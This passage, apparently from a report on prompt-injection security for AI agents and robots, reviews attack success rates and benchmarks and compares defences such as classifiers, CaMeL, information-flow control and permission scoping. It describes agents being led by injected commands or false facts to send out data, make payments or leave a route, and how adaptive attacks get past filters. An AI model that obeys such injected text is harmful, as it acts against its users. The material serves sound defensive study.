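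False facts worked better than injected commands. With DeepSeek-V4-Pro, commands changed 80% of plans and achieved the attacker's goal 35% of the time. The difference between commands and false facts was largest for Qwen-3.6-Plus in a household simulator, where commands changed 6% of plans and false facts changed all of them. As with the restructuring email, a model that has learned to reject orders from the wrong source may still have no way of knowing that a statement is false.

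Liu and colleagues assume that the attacker can already alter the robot's record of its surroundings, and they do not specify how. Their percentages therefore don't include the chance of gaining that access. They also tried the attack on a real humanoid robot that had to walk a set route and return. With the false record, it left the route and walked towards a computer. The robot sent no camera images to the planning model, so the researchers typed in a description of the room. They present this test as a proof of concept and give no success rate.

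### Checks outside the planning model

Text can change a robot's goal, the object it handles or its destination, so checks have to cover whichever of these could do harm, as well as limit the robot's force.

| What the text changes | Example | Possible check |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the path is clear | A car drives towards an obstacle | A separate obstacle detector that can apply the brakes |
| The destination | A drone lands on the wrong roof | A list of permitted landing areas that the operator sets |
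| The object | An arm picks up the wrong package | A barcode scan against the original order |
| A device's state | A window opens | Confirmation from the resident |
| A recorded fact | A door appears as closed when it is open | A second sensor that writes to a separate record |

An obstacle detector that controlled the brakes would have stopped the small car in the university building, however GPT-4o interpreted the sign. It wouldn't have kept the drone from landing on the wrong roof, because a smooth landing there breaks no rule about speed or distance. The list of landing areas might not help in an emergency far from any of them.

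Burbano and colleagues doubt that robots can ignore text or obey only people they can authenticate. Authentication can work in a household with a few known members, but a car on a public road has to respond to a sign held up by a road worker it has never seen. They conclude that the machine must judge whether an instruction suits its situation and task. A model would probably make that judgement and could get it wrong, so the car still needs the separate brake.

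The checks also have to run where the agent can't switch them off. In the Unitree case, an attacker gained administrator rights on the agent's computer and could have switched off any limit that existed only as software there. A manufacturer can reduce this risk by putting the limits on a separate controller that accepts movement requests from the agent but no changes to its own settings.

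## How often injected text leads to action

Published attack success rates for agents range from 0% to nearly 100%, and InjecAgent, AIShellJack, LogJack and the robot experiments alone cover most of that range. The attack success rate is the share of attempts in which the agent followed the injected instructions, so it depends heavily on which attempts the researchers chose.

### What changes the rate

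How often injected text leads to action depends heavily on the model. *Prompt Injection Robustness*, a summary of test results for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, compares that model with older ones acting as browser agents without added safeguards. Attacks succeeded 80% of the time against Claude Opus 4.6 and in one of 148 cases against Mythos Preview.

How often injected text succeeds can also depend on the environment in which the agent works. In Anthropic's February 2026 tests of Opus 4.6, as reported by VentureBeat, all 200 attempts failed in a restricted coding environment. When the same model operated a computer through its graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time.

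In the simulated kitchen, the robot got much further with the attacker's two-step goal than with the four-step one.

The last two factors are how often the attacker can try and whether they learn from failure. Someone who sends one email and never sees the result is much less likely to succeed than someone who can privately test hundreds of versions on the same product.

All these rates are conditional on an attack taking place, and usually on the agent reading the text, so they don't measure how likely a company is to suffer a theft this year.

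### One attempt and a hundred

Repetition raises the risk, as with the planted passage that employees' searches kept retrieving. If n independent attempts each succeed with probability p, then

P(at least one success) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a model resists 99% of attacks and each attempt is independent, an attacker who tries 100 times has about a 63% chance (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) of succeeding at least once.

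Real attempts aren't independent, though. The next table compares the formula with two series of measurements. The Opus 4.5 measurements come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, which reports a benchmark by the security company Gray Swan. The Opus 4.6 measurements are VentureBeat's figures for computer use without safeguards.

| Model | Attempts | Formula | Measured |
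|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 1 | – | 4.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1 | – | 17.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 200 | Almost 100% | 78.6% |

The formula overshoots mainly because some situations are more vulnerable than others. In an extreme case, 1% of an agent's tasks are always vulnerable and the other 99% never are. The average success rate is 1%, but a hundred attempts on a randomly chosen task still have only a 1% chance of succeeding at least once, because repeating an attack on a safe task achieves nothing. Smaller differences make the formula overshoot by less.

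The formula may also underestimate the risk, because an attacker who rewrites the text after each refusal may have a better chance on the fiftieth attempt than on the first.

An attacker who doesn't care which victim falls for the attack can ignore most of this. If a thousand different agents each read one malicious email and the average success rate is 1%, ten attacks will succeed on average. Dependence between the attempts affects how far the actual number strays from ten, but not the average. A low rate is therefore more reassuring for a single company facing a single email than for a vendor with millions of customers.

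### AgentDojo and the trouble with fixed attacks

AgentDojo is a widely used benchmark for agents that call tools. It simulates a bank, a travel booking service, team chat in Slack, and an office workspace with email, calendar and files. Each of its more than 900 test cases pairs a user's task, such as summarising unread emails and forwarding the summary to a team leader, with an attacker's task, such as sending calendar entries to an outside server.

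Each test runs as follows:

1. The program puts the attacker's text where an outsider could plausibly write, for instance in the body of an email.
2. The agent receives the user's request and works through it with the simulated tools.
3. When the agent finishes, ordinary code inspects the simulated world to see whether the email went out or the money moved.

The third step avoids a common source of error because it doesn't need a second model to judge whether the attack worked. An agent that announces a transfer but never makes it doesn't count as compromised. AgentDojo also gives the attacker's tasks to the agent as if a user had requested them. If the agent can't do a task even then, failing to do it under attack doesn't show that the agent resisted.

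Developers often test a defence on a benchmark's fixed set of attack texts, and they can keep adjusting the defence until those attacks fail. A filter tuned to the test's phrasing will score well but may miss attacks phrased differently. Wang and colleagues found that 14 of the 37 attack papers they reviewed used automated search to produce attack texts, while evaluations of defences still relied mostly on hand-written templates. They warn that this creates a "false sense of security".

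*Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, published in June 2026, measured how often attacks found by automated search succeeded on 80 AgentDojo task pairs. Against Qwen3-4B, a small open model, attacks that used only the model's responses succeeded 45.2% of the time. Attacks that used its internal values succeeded 24.1% of the time, which the researchers attribute to unstable results when the search is limited to a practical amount of computing. At least with these two methods, keeping a model's weights secret would have given little protection.

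Attackers didn't need to know what the user would ask. Injected texts optimised for a range of tasks worked at least as well as those written for a single task, and they also worked in tasks and settings they hadn't been optimised for. Stronger attacking models wrote more effective texts, although some safety-trained models refused to write any.

GPT-5 was much harder to attack. Texts developed on small open models didn't work on it, and when the researchers ran the search against GPT-5 directly, about 5% of attacks succeeded. They also report a 30% success rate for four independent attempts. If each attempt succeeds 5% of the time, the chance that at least one of four succeeds can't exceed 20%, even if the attempts aren't independent, so the two figures must count attempts differently. The search requires many queries to the target model, which is a real obstacle but not a prohibitive one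 when anyone can sign up for the product. By late 2026, GPT-5 and the other models tested are all over a year old.

### Tasks in which the agent has to obey what it reads

Suppose a user tells the office assistant to read a supplier's email, pay the invoice if the goods have shipped, and ask Dana if they haven't. The assistant can't do this unless the supplier's words influence whether it pays. A defence that keeps all outside text from affecting the agent's actions would block every attack hidden in the email but also make the task impossible.

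Wang and colleagues call such tasks context-dependent. Older benchmarks mostly leave them out, so the team built AgentPI. It includes five kinds of these tasks, such as following the instructions in a configuration file or making a choice based on a condition in the data, and attacks tailored to each kind.

Researchers tested eight defences on AgentPI, from text filters to programs that monitor the agent's actions. They scored each defence on trustworthiness (security and the ability to explain a decision), usefulness and speed, and none did well on all three. Text filters were fast, but cleverly manipulated attacks got past them. Defences that control actions could enforce strict limits, but some needed up to three times as much computing as an unprotected agent, and others refused so early that the agent was no use for complex work.

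An attack success rate is hard to interpret without the share of ordinary tasks that the agent still completes, because an agent that refuses everything has a rate of zero.

### What the developers report

A system card is a developer's report on its tests of a new model. Anthropic's cards give injection results separately for each channel, which shows how unevenly a single model can perform across them. The figures in this table come from *Prompt Injection Robustness*. In the computer-use test, the models could reason at length before acting, but turning that off changed the rates by less than three percentage points.

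| Model | Computer use, one attempt | Browser, no added safeguards | Browser, with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 17.8% | 80.4% | 7.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 12.0% | 55.4% | 4.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 0.43% | 0.68% | 0% |

Safeguards cut the success rate of injection attacks on Opus 4.6 in the browser by a factor of eleven. Mythos Preview had an even lower rate without safeguards, so in this test using the newer model helped more than adding safeguards to the older one. The safeguards helped less in computer use, where VentureBeat reports that they lowered the rate for Opus 4.6 after 200 attempts from 78.6% to 57.1%.

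The browser results have since improved again. According to The Decoder, no attack succeeded against Claude Opus 5 as a browser agent in 129 test scenarios. Even if those scenarios are a fair sample of what attackers would try, the true success rate could still be as high as about 2.3% (the upper end of a 95% confidence interval).

Attack success rates from different system cards may not be comparable. For adaptive attacks in coding, a blog post by Digital Applied (2026) cites success rates of 2.09% for Opus 4.8 and 0.41% for Claude Fable 5, with 200 attempts per scenario. The older Opus 4.6 had scored 0%. Opus 4.8 might really be more vulnerable than Opus 4.6, but a harder test seems more likely.

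Gray Swan's benchmark comes from outside Anthropic, which makes it easier to use for comparing models. The Decoder reports that after 15 attempts, attackers had succeeded 5.5% of the time against Opus 4.8, 2.8% against Fable 5, 2.6% against Mythos 5 and 2.0% against Opus 5. The Fable and Mythos models of each generation are the same model with different safeguards, mostly for biology and cybersecurity (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Fable and Mythos 5.2*), yet the rates for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 differ by 0.2 percentage points, so small gaps between models mean little.

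Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5, dated 22 September, reports results similar to or better than those of Opus 5 on every injection test it includes, but also a weakness compared with earlier models. Companies often use cheap models for high-volume work such as sorting mail, so those models' resistance to injection matters too. *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes progress on this with Claude Haiku 5.5.

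OpenAI reports direct and indirect injection separately and averages its figures over many test environments. The table combines August 2026 results from TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* with October results from *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026).

| Model | Direct attacks that succeeded | Indirect attacks that succeeded |
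|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | about 0.05% | 3.77% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | – | 3.32% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | – | 2.94% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 0.01% | 2.87% |

Indirect attacks were about 75 times as likely to succeed as direct ones against GPT-5.6 Sol, and nearly 300 times as likely against GPT-6 Sol. If the two sets of tests are comparable, OpenAI cut the success rate of direct attacks by four-fifths between August and October, but that of indirect attacks by only a quarter. One plausible reason is that an attempt to override the operator in the user's own message is easier to recognise than an instruction buried in a document the user asked about. TechRepublic stresses that these rates are shares of test attacks, not the probability of a breach in real use. OpenAI describes GPT-6 Astra, its larger model, as significantly more robust to injection than GPT-5.6 Sol.

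The available comparisons for Google's models come from outside the company. In the Gray Swan test that included Opus 4.5, attack success rates against Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1 went as high as 92%. Gemini 4 appears to be far more resistant. PromptArmor says its *FrontierBreach* benchmark is the only known one with any successful attacks on Gemini 4 Carbon. The benchmark uses long office tasks, such as analysing a bond portfolio and recommending trades. PromptArmor generates the test attacks from ones it has found in real products, and it has a commercial interest in showing that models can still fail.

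Open competitions put models under more pressure than most laboratory tests because many people look for weaknesses at the same time. Gray Swan ran one with the British and American government AI institutes and developers including OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. Contestants had to make an agent take a harmful action without the user noticing. They made more than 272,000 attempts and succeeded at least once against every model. The success rate per attempt could still have been very low, since even a rate of one in 10,000 would have produced about 27 successes.

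Cards from different companies differ in model, channel, goal, attacker and number of attempts at once, so any of these could explain a gap between their results. *Measuring Indirect Prompt Injection in AI Agents* (Salbego, 2026), an October study of 14 models, takes the more useful approach of using adaptive attacks and isolating one variable at a time.

### Entry points that few people test

Nearly all the figures above concern text that an agent reads through a tool or on a screen. Shahriar and colleagues sorted 74 attack papers by where the attack enters. Tool responses accounted for 24 papers, and the environment the agent observes, such as a web page, for 20. Only five papers covered attacks through messages from other agents, and none covered attacks through the agent's reflection on its own work.

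A vendor's 0% result for browsing is therefore weak evidence of how a team of agents that pass summaries to each other would perform. Training makes models more resistant to injection through the channels that researchers test, but developers have no benchmark to improve against for the others. Most of the work in the survey also uses a single agent, GPT models, and text or code instead of images.

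About half of the attacks in the survey work only on agents. Roughly two in five also work on a plain language model, and some of those become more effective once the model has tools and memory. Safety results for a chat model can therefore overstate how safe an agent built on the same model will be.

### Testing the whole system

Some of the worst flaws of 2026 would not have shown up in any of these success rates. Gemini CLI loaded a stranger's settings file before the model read anything. Tests of indirect injection also don't cover links like the one in Reprompt, which delivered the attacker's words as the user's own message. In other cases, the model failed but something outside it prevented the harm. Both kinds of case are reasons to test the complete product.

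A framework from the chipmaker NVIDIA and the security company Lakera measures risk at each step of an agent's workflow instead of only at the end. For example, a tester could send the office assistant 100 hostile emails and count how many get past each step.

| Step | Emails still having an effect |
|---|---|
| The assistant reads the email | 80 |
| The false claim appears in its summary | 30 |
| It tries to send data to the attacker | 10 |
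| The message gets past the recipient check | 1 |

In this invented example, the attack success rate is 1%, but that rate alone doesn't show two problems. First, the recipient check stops nine out of ten attempts to send data, so an update that disables it would raise the rate to 10% with no change in the model. Second, 30 summaries contain a false claim that could mislead the user or another agent, and a test that looks only at outgoing messages would miss them.

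AgentXploit searches an agent's source code for paths from untrusted text to dangerous actions. This can reveal paths that no test text used, such as an error message that quotes a stranger's input and goes straight into the prompt. However, the code doesn't show how often a model would follow such a path. A tester can use the search to decide where to plant text, then measure each step to see how far the text gets.

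Both kinds of testing need to be repeated whenever the system changes. A new model can respond differently to the same email, and adding a tool gives every existing source another possible sink.

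## Defences that separate untrusted text from dangerous actions

Training, classifiers and markers around outside text make a model less likely to obey an injection. Other designs assume the model will sometimes obey, and limit what the surrounding program carries out.

### Lowering the chance that the model obeys

Developers train models on examples in which outside data contains instructions, so that the models learn to follow the user instead. Classifiers, usually small separate models, screen text before the agent reads it and remove whatever looks like an injection. Marking, such as the spotlighting in Microsoft's Azure DevOps server, leaves the text in place but labels it as data. A simpler measure is to remind the model of the user's request.

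*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested ten defences on AgentDojo and on AgentDyn, a benchmark with more open-ended tasks. It first used AgentDojo's own fixed attack text, then had a second model rewrite each injection over six rounds, given only how often earlier versions had worked. The table combines the paper's results for GPT-4o mini, an old and easily fooled model, on 57 ordinary tasks and 389 attacks in AgentDojo's banking, Slack and travel environments.

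| Defence | Ordinary tasks completed | Fixed attack succeeded | Rewritten attacks succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67% | 59% | 52% |
| Reminder of the user's request | 68% | 39% | 40% |
| Spotlighting | 60% | 52% | 47% |
| PromptGuard (classifier) | 63% | 54% | 49% |
| ProtectAI (classifier) | 47% | 7% | 15% |
| PIGuard (classifier) | 44% | 0% | 28% |
| DataFilter (a model that cleans the text) | 65% | 13% | 33% |

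A developer who tested PIGuard only on the fixed text would have seen a perfect score. PIGuard also removed harmless content that the agent needed, so the agent finished a third fewer tasks. Against defences that were already weak, the rewritten attacks sometimes did worse than the fixed one, because Ma and colleagues required them to differ from all the starting texts.

Training lowers the average success rate of attacks, but neither it nor any of the other methods sets an upper bound on the risk. A classifier's error rate is an average over the texts it was tested on, and an attacker can keep looking for texts it misses. Ma and colleagues cite research in which attackers got past many published defences more than 90% of the time. Those attackers knew the defence, had the model's weights and used a great deal of computing power. OpenAI also objected to filters in March 2026, arguing that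 spotting a well-written injection amounts to detecting a lie.

### The Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) is a rule for designers. Until models can reliably detect and refuse injections, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in one session:

- A: it processes untrustworthy input.
- B: it has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- C: it can change things or communicate with the outside.

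An agent that needs all three properties must have supervision, such as human approval. The rule resembles Willison's lethal trifecta, but property C also covers actions such as deleting a file or opening a door.

Meta's example is an email assistant that receives spam with instructions to forward the user's inbox. The designer can remove A (untrusted input) by letting the assistant read only email from trusted senders, B (access to private data) by keeping real data away from it, or C (the ability to act externally) by letting it send email only to trusted recipients or only after a person has checked the draft. Restricting senders can still let in untrusted text, since a trusted colleague may forward a stranger's message.

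An agent can also change which properties it has during a session. It might browse the web without access to private data, then lose its outside connections before it opens internal systems. That loss has to be permanent, because the web text is still in the context.

Meta reports no test results for the rule and warns that it doesn't prevent lesser harms such as false information in an answer. The rule works badly for background jobs because nobody is there to approve their actions. An office assistant that reads mail, knows the company's files and sends replies has all three properties, so for many useful agents the rule amounts to asking a person for approval.

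### Fixing the plan before the agent reads anything

Outside text can't add a step to a plan that a model wrote before the text arrived. Gong and Deng (2026), in *PlanGuard*, use such a plan to check an otherwise ordinary agent:

1. A separate planner reads only the user's request and the tool definitions, and lists the calls that the task should need.
2. The agent works as usual and reads outside text.
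3. The program compares each call with the list. It runs a call that matches exactly and blocks a call to any tool that isn't listed.
4. If the tool is listed but the arguments differ, another model judges whether the difference is harmless.

They ran the 1,054 InjecAgent cases on DeepSeek-V3.2 and told the agent to obey commands in tool results, so that the model's own caution wouldn't hide the effect of the defence. The defence reduced the attack success rate from 72.8% to 0%. Adding step 4 cut the program's false alarms from 27% to about 1% of harmless cases in one half of the benchmark, and from 38% to about 3% in the other.

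The 0% result is weaker evidence than it appears, because step 3 alone was enough to stop InjecAgent's attacks, which generally call for a tool that the user's task doesn't need. If the user asks the agent to send an email and the injection changes only the recipient, the model in step 4 must decide whether to allow it. That model reads the agent's reasoning, which the injection may have influenced.

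### CaMeL

CaMeL, a 2025 design by Debenedetti and colleagues, keeps the planning model away from outside text for the whole task. It builds on Willison's "dual LLM" proposal of 2023. *CaMeLoT* (2026) describes its parts, which would work like this if a user asked the office assistant to send the March budget to the address in Dana's latest email:

1. The planning model reads only the request. It writes a short program in a restricted form of Python: find the email, extract the address, fetch the budget, send it.
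2. An interpreter runs the program and calls the tools.
3. A quarantined model, which has no tools, reads the email and returns the address. The interpreter stores the address in a variable.
4. The interpreter tags every value with its origin and with who may read it.
5. Before each tool call, a policy checks the tags on the arguments and allows or denies the call.

An injection in Dana's email can't add a call, but it can make the quarantined model return the wrong address. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) likewise explains that splitting the models protects the sequence of steps, while the data passing through those steps needs tags and policies. A policy could, for instance, block sending a confidential document to anyone without permission to read it, wherever the address came from.

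*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) tests this distinction with machine-checked definitions. In its example without tags, the quarantined model quoted private notes in a reply, which the fixed plan then sent. With tags, the program blocked the reply however the quarantined model behaved. A smaller leak remained if the attacker could see refused requests with their arguments, since the arguments might depend on the notes. Showing the attacker only the refused tool's name leaked nothing. CaMeL has a strict mode that is meant to close this leak, but the analysis doesn't cover it.

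Policies are harder to write for agents that operate a computer through its screen. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* leaves them out, instead restricting how the program may query the quarantined model and adding redundant checks inside it.

Estimates of how much CaMeL reduces an agent's usefulness differ widely. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) describes the reduction as comparatively modest and predicts that it will shrink as models get better at planning and writing code. In Ma and colleagues' tests, the share of ordinary AgentDojo tasks that the agent completed fell from 67% to 26% with GPT-4o mini and from 70% to 40% with Claude Haiku 4.5. These are small models, which may struggle to write a correct program in advance. CaMeL was also the most effective defence against attacks in those tests. No attack succeeded in the banking and Slack environments with any of five models, and the highest success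 rate in the travel environment was about 5%.

### Information-flow control

CaMeL's tags are a form of information-flow control. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, developed a more flexible version at Microsoft, called FIDES. It gives each piece of data one label for integrity (whether it comes from a trusted source) and another for confidentiality (who may read it). Anything the agent derives from two pieces of data gets the stricter combination of their labels:

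label(x and y together) = label(x) ⊔ label(y)

For integrity, data that combines trusted and untrusted sources is untrusted. For confidentiality, the combined data may go only to people who are allowed to read both sources. If only Dana and Omar may read the budget, and only Dana and Priya may read the salary list, a summary of both may go only to Dana.

Under this rule, a single email from a stranger makes the agent's entire context untrusted, and a strict policy then blocks every consequential call. FIDES avoids some of these blocks by hiding untrusted text from the planning model. If a tool result would lower the context's label, the program stores the result in a variable, which the planning model can pass on without reading. When the next step depends on the contents, a quarantined model reads them and answers in a fixed format. If the answer can only be yes or no, an attacker can use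 it to steer the agent toward only two outcomes.

FIDES stopped every attack in the AgentDojo benchmark when it enforced suitable policies. When Costa and colleagues turned the policy checks off, attacks got through every planner they tried, including FIDES, so hiding data wasn't enough by itself. FIDES with policies enforced completed 8% more tasks than a basic planner when both used GPT-4o, and 16% more when both used OpenAI's o1. Without the checks, FIDES's extra machinery lowered task completion by 6.3%.

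Unlike a classifier, which gives only a score, information-flow control can prove that changing the untrusted input can't change anything labelled trusted. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) includes a theorem of this kind, called a noninterference theorem. In the paper's email example, an injection couldn't alter the subject or body. The recipient's address came from an untrusted email, so it kept its untrusted label, which a policy could check. Such proofs depend on correct labels and policies. FIDES also assumes that tool descriptions are trustworthy, so its guarantee doesn't cover poisoned descriptions.

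Some systems add similar checks without rebuilding the agent. *AGENTARMOR* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) turns the record of a run into a graph of which inputs influenced which tool calls, then checks the graph against security rules. On AgentDojo, attacks succeeded 3% of the time and usefulness fell by about 1%. The system infers these influences from what the model read and wrote, so it can miss some. In the paper's comparison with seven other defences, only a fine-tuned model did better.

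The next table compares four designs that restrict actions, again with GPT-4o mini and rewritten attacks. Progent enforces rules about tools and their arguments. DRIFT plans in advance and has a model judge departures from the plan. ROPE, developed by several of the AutoDojo researchers, allows a sensitive argument only if its value traces back to the user.

| Design | AgentDojo tasks completed | AgentDojo attacks succeeded | AgentDyn tasks completed | AgentDyn attacks succeeded |
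|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67% | 52% | 47% | 59% |
| Progent | 63% | 8% | 7% | 13% |
| DRIFT | 49% | 6% | 18% | 8% |
| CaMeL | 26% | under 1% | – | – |
| ROPE | 60% | 4% | 43% | 3% |

Progent seems to barely reduce the agent's usefulness on AgentDojo, but it left the agent almost useless on the more open-ended tasks. A developer should therefore measure how much a defence reduces usefulness on the work the agent will actually do.

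### Separate permissions for coding agents

Coding agents often split a job among several sub-agents. Bouras, Dai and Mechtaev (2026), in *Authority Is Not a String*, point out that a single policy for the whole job has to permit everything any sub-agent needs. If one sub-agent has to edit source code, the policy also lets the sub-agent that runs the tests edit it, even though the test output may contain a stranger's text.

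Their system, CapScope, gives each sub-agent its own permissions:

1. Before the agent opens any file, a model reads the developer's request and the names of the project's files, and predicts which files and commands the job will need.
2. The program turns this prediction into a fixed upper limit and stores it where the agent can't change it.
3. When the main agent delegates a task, it requests permissions for the sub-agent. The program grants only those within the limit.
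4. Before each tool call, the program checks the permissions of the sub-agent that made it.

A permission consists of a type of action (read, write or run) and a scope, such as one folder. CapScope checks every part of a compound command, so permission to run the tests doesn't cover a second command added to the test command.

Bouras and colleagues tested Qwen3.5-Flash on five small Python repairs. They put injections in the project's README, AGENTS.md, a skill file, a source comment and test output. Each row of the table covers 75 runs.

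| Permissions | Attack carried out | Repair completed | Mean time |
|---|---|---|---|
| No restrictions | 47 | 72 | 145 seconds |
| Fixed list of forbidden actions | 46 | 70 | 140 seconds |
| One policy written for the job | 33 | 68 | 194 seconds |
| CapScope | 3 | 68 | 316 seconds |

The list of forbidden actions hardly helped because the attacker asked for ordinary-looking changes inside the project. With CapScope, the model still attempted the attacker's action in 34 runs, and many of those attempts failed only because the program refused them. The agent often tried again after a refusal, which accounts for some of the extra time. In two of the seven failed repairs, the prediction in step 1 had left out a permission the job needed.

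All three successful attacks came through AGENTS.md. Bouras and colleagues explain that a permission can be broader than the task requires, and that injected text can influence which permissions the main agent requests. CapScope doesn't protect secrets, since a permitted read followed by a permitted write can move data. The agent still needs a sandbox for the tests it runs.

### The office assistant with labels

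Labels can close many of the fictional office assistant's 20 source-sink pairs. How many depends on these assumptions:

- The user's messages are genuine, and the tools do only what their descriptions promise.
- The program assigns the labels and keeps them on everything that untrusted text influences, including summaries, choices of tool and saved notes.
- The owner has reviewed the configuration files and tool descriptions, so the program treats them as trusted.
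- Untrusted data can't influence an email or network request unless the user approves the exact contents and destination, and can't open the door unless the receptionist approves.
- The program shows untrusted data as plain text, without images or links, and never lets it influence code that the assistant runs.
- The program logs every step, whatever its label.

A source-sink pair counts as open if an outsider's text can affect the sink without being blocked or needing approval. A program that labels only mail and web pages, and drops the label when the same words return through another tool or from memory, closes four pairs and leaves 16 open. It closes eight more if it also labels tool results that contain outsiders' words and keeps labels in memory.

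| Source | Network and email | Formatted display | Code runner | Logs | Door lock |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Configuration and tool descriptions | Open | Open | Open | Open | Open |
| Mail and web pages | Approval | Blocked | Blocked | Open | Approval |
| Tool results | Approval | Blocked | Blocked | Open | Approval |
| Memory | Approval | Blocked | Blocked | Open | Approval |

Eight pairs stay open. Five start from configuration and tool descriptions, where the agent fully trusts any hostile text that gets past the owner's review. The other three end in the logs, so any agent that reads the logs has to treat them as untrusted too. The safety of six more pairs depends on the people who approve the actions. The program closes the remaining six by itself if the labels are right.

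The assistant also loses some useful functions. It can't run code to add up a supplier's spreadsheet or show a working link to a delivery page, and it needs approval for every reply that draws on incoming mail. The owner could let it add up the spreadsheet in a sandbox with no network access and no other files. The count also leaves out false statements, which can mislead the user even in plain text.

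### When the right action depends on a stranger's words

Separating untrusted text from dangerous actions works best when the user specifies everything in advance. Ma and colleagues sorted AgentDojo's tasks by how much each depends on outside content. The table shows how often attacks on GPT-4o mini succeeded.

| What the user leaves open | Example | Fixed attack, no defence | Rewritten attacks, PIGuard |
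|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Change my address to the one given here | 43% | 17% |
| Details such as amount or recipient | Pay the bill in this file | 64% | 31% |
| The action itself | Do everything on my online to-do list | 88% | 54% |

The last row is based on only 24 attacks. When the user asks the agent to carry out a list of tasks, an injection can look like just another item on the list. Progent, DRIFT and ROPE kept attack success rates at or below 11% for all three kinds of task. But for many of the tasks in the last row, Progent and DRIFT allowed only read-only tools, so the agent couldn't have changed anything on the user's behalf either.

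In the review that introduced the AgentPI benchmark, Wang and colleagues judged that 34 of 41 published defences can't support tasks whose next step depends on what the agent finds. In their tests on GPT-4o mini, the defences Progent and Melon stopped nearly all attacks that switched the agent to another tool. They did little better than no defence when the attack changed an argument in a tool call, faked the condition for a decision or corrupted a calculation. Each resulting call used a permitted tool in a plausible way.

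Suppose a support ticket asks the office assistant to reset an account, which is part of the assistant's job. A label showing that a stranger wrote the request adds no new information, so the program needs separate evidence, such as proof that the sender owns the account. Where no such evidence exists, the company must either accept the risk or have a person decide.

An attack can also bias a decision without giving any command. Qu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity*, give the example of a paper that calls itself the best in its field, which leads a reviewing agent to score it too highly. They argue that a secure agent needs four properties together:

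- Instruction integrity: every action traces back to an instruction from the user.
- Data-flow integrity: data reaches only permitted destinations.
- Tool integrity: tools do nothing beyond their declared behaviour.
- Judgement integrity: irrelevant text doesn't change the agent's decisions.

They write the last property as

J(q, d ⊕ δ) = J(q, d)

where J is the agent's decision, q the user's request, d the data it has to read, and δ added text that doesn't change the correct answer. Qu and colleagues rate CaMeL as fully enforcing instruction and data-flow integrity, but not the other two. None of the 11 systems they assessed covers all four. Judgement is the hardest to protect because the untrusted data is the evidence for the decision, so the program can't keep the two apart. The definition also depends on knowing what is irrelevant. Praise from experts is padding in a paper under review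 but may be real evidence in a comparison of products.

### Stronger models or stricter separation

These tasks are an argument for relying on better models, since only a good judge of evidence can defend against a biased judgement. OpenAI expects that a maximally intelligent model would resist social engineering better than a human employee, though using one isn't always feasible or worth the money. Ma and colleagues' results give this view some support. With no defence, Claude Haiku 4.5 fell for the fixed attack 0.3% of the time and for rewritten attacks 1.8% of the time. Adding CaMeL removed most of that small risk but lowered the task completion rate by 30 percentage points.

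Supporters of strict separation reply that the 1.8% figure was measured against one kind of attacker, which had six rounds to improve each text, and doesn't guarantee the same result against another. A rule that an agent may pay only listed accounts holds no matter how clever the injection is. Qu and colleagues concede that strict separation limits what an agent can do, but warn that relaxing it brings back the confusion between instructions and data.

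The two sides disagree partly because they have different tasks in mind. A company can list its permitted payout accounts, and a wrong payment is costly, so a strict rule is worth some inconvenience. Nobody can write a comparable rule for choosing the best of five suppliers. Separation may also become more practical as models improve, if *Can CaMeLs Talk?* is right that CaMeL's drawbacks shrink with better planning.

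### Advice published in 2026

The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (June 2026), from an industry body of leading AI developers, advises against relying on detection alone. It recommends combining classifiers and training with limits outside the model's reasoning that no text in the context can override, such as restricted tools and network access. Classifiers and training reduce the number of attacks that reach those limits. The report presents CaMeL as an example of a design with deterministic guarantees.

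The Forum also recommends giving an agent only the access it needs, and mentions the Rule of Two as an option for higher-risk uses. It recommends confirmation before irreversible or high-stakes actions, but warns that careless approvals can create an illusion of oversight and that checking every output is impractical when many agents work in parallel. It leaves open whether programs should grant permissions for one step and revoke them immediately afterwards, because this would interfere with recurring jobs such as updating a calendar every day.

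Formal standards were less specific to agents. According to the Frontier Model Forum, established standards such as ISO/IEC 27001 and the cybersecurity framework from NIST, the US standards agency, are still relevant to the infrastructure that agents run on. But the Forum notes that the NIST framework, first released in 2014, was not designed for agents. NIST had asked for information on agent security, and Anthropic responded in March 2026. For MCP, the Forum refers to guidance that the US National Security Agency published in May and cautions that the protocol's access controls protect users only if developers implement them carefully.
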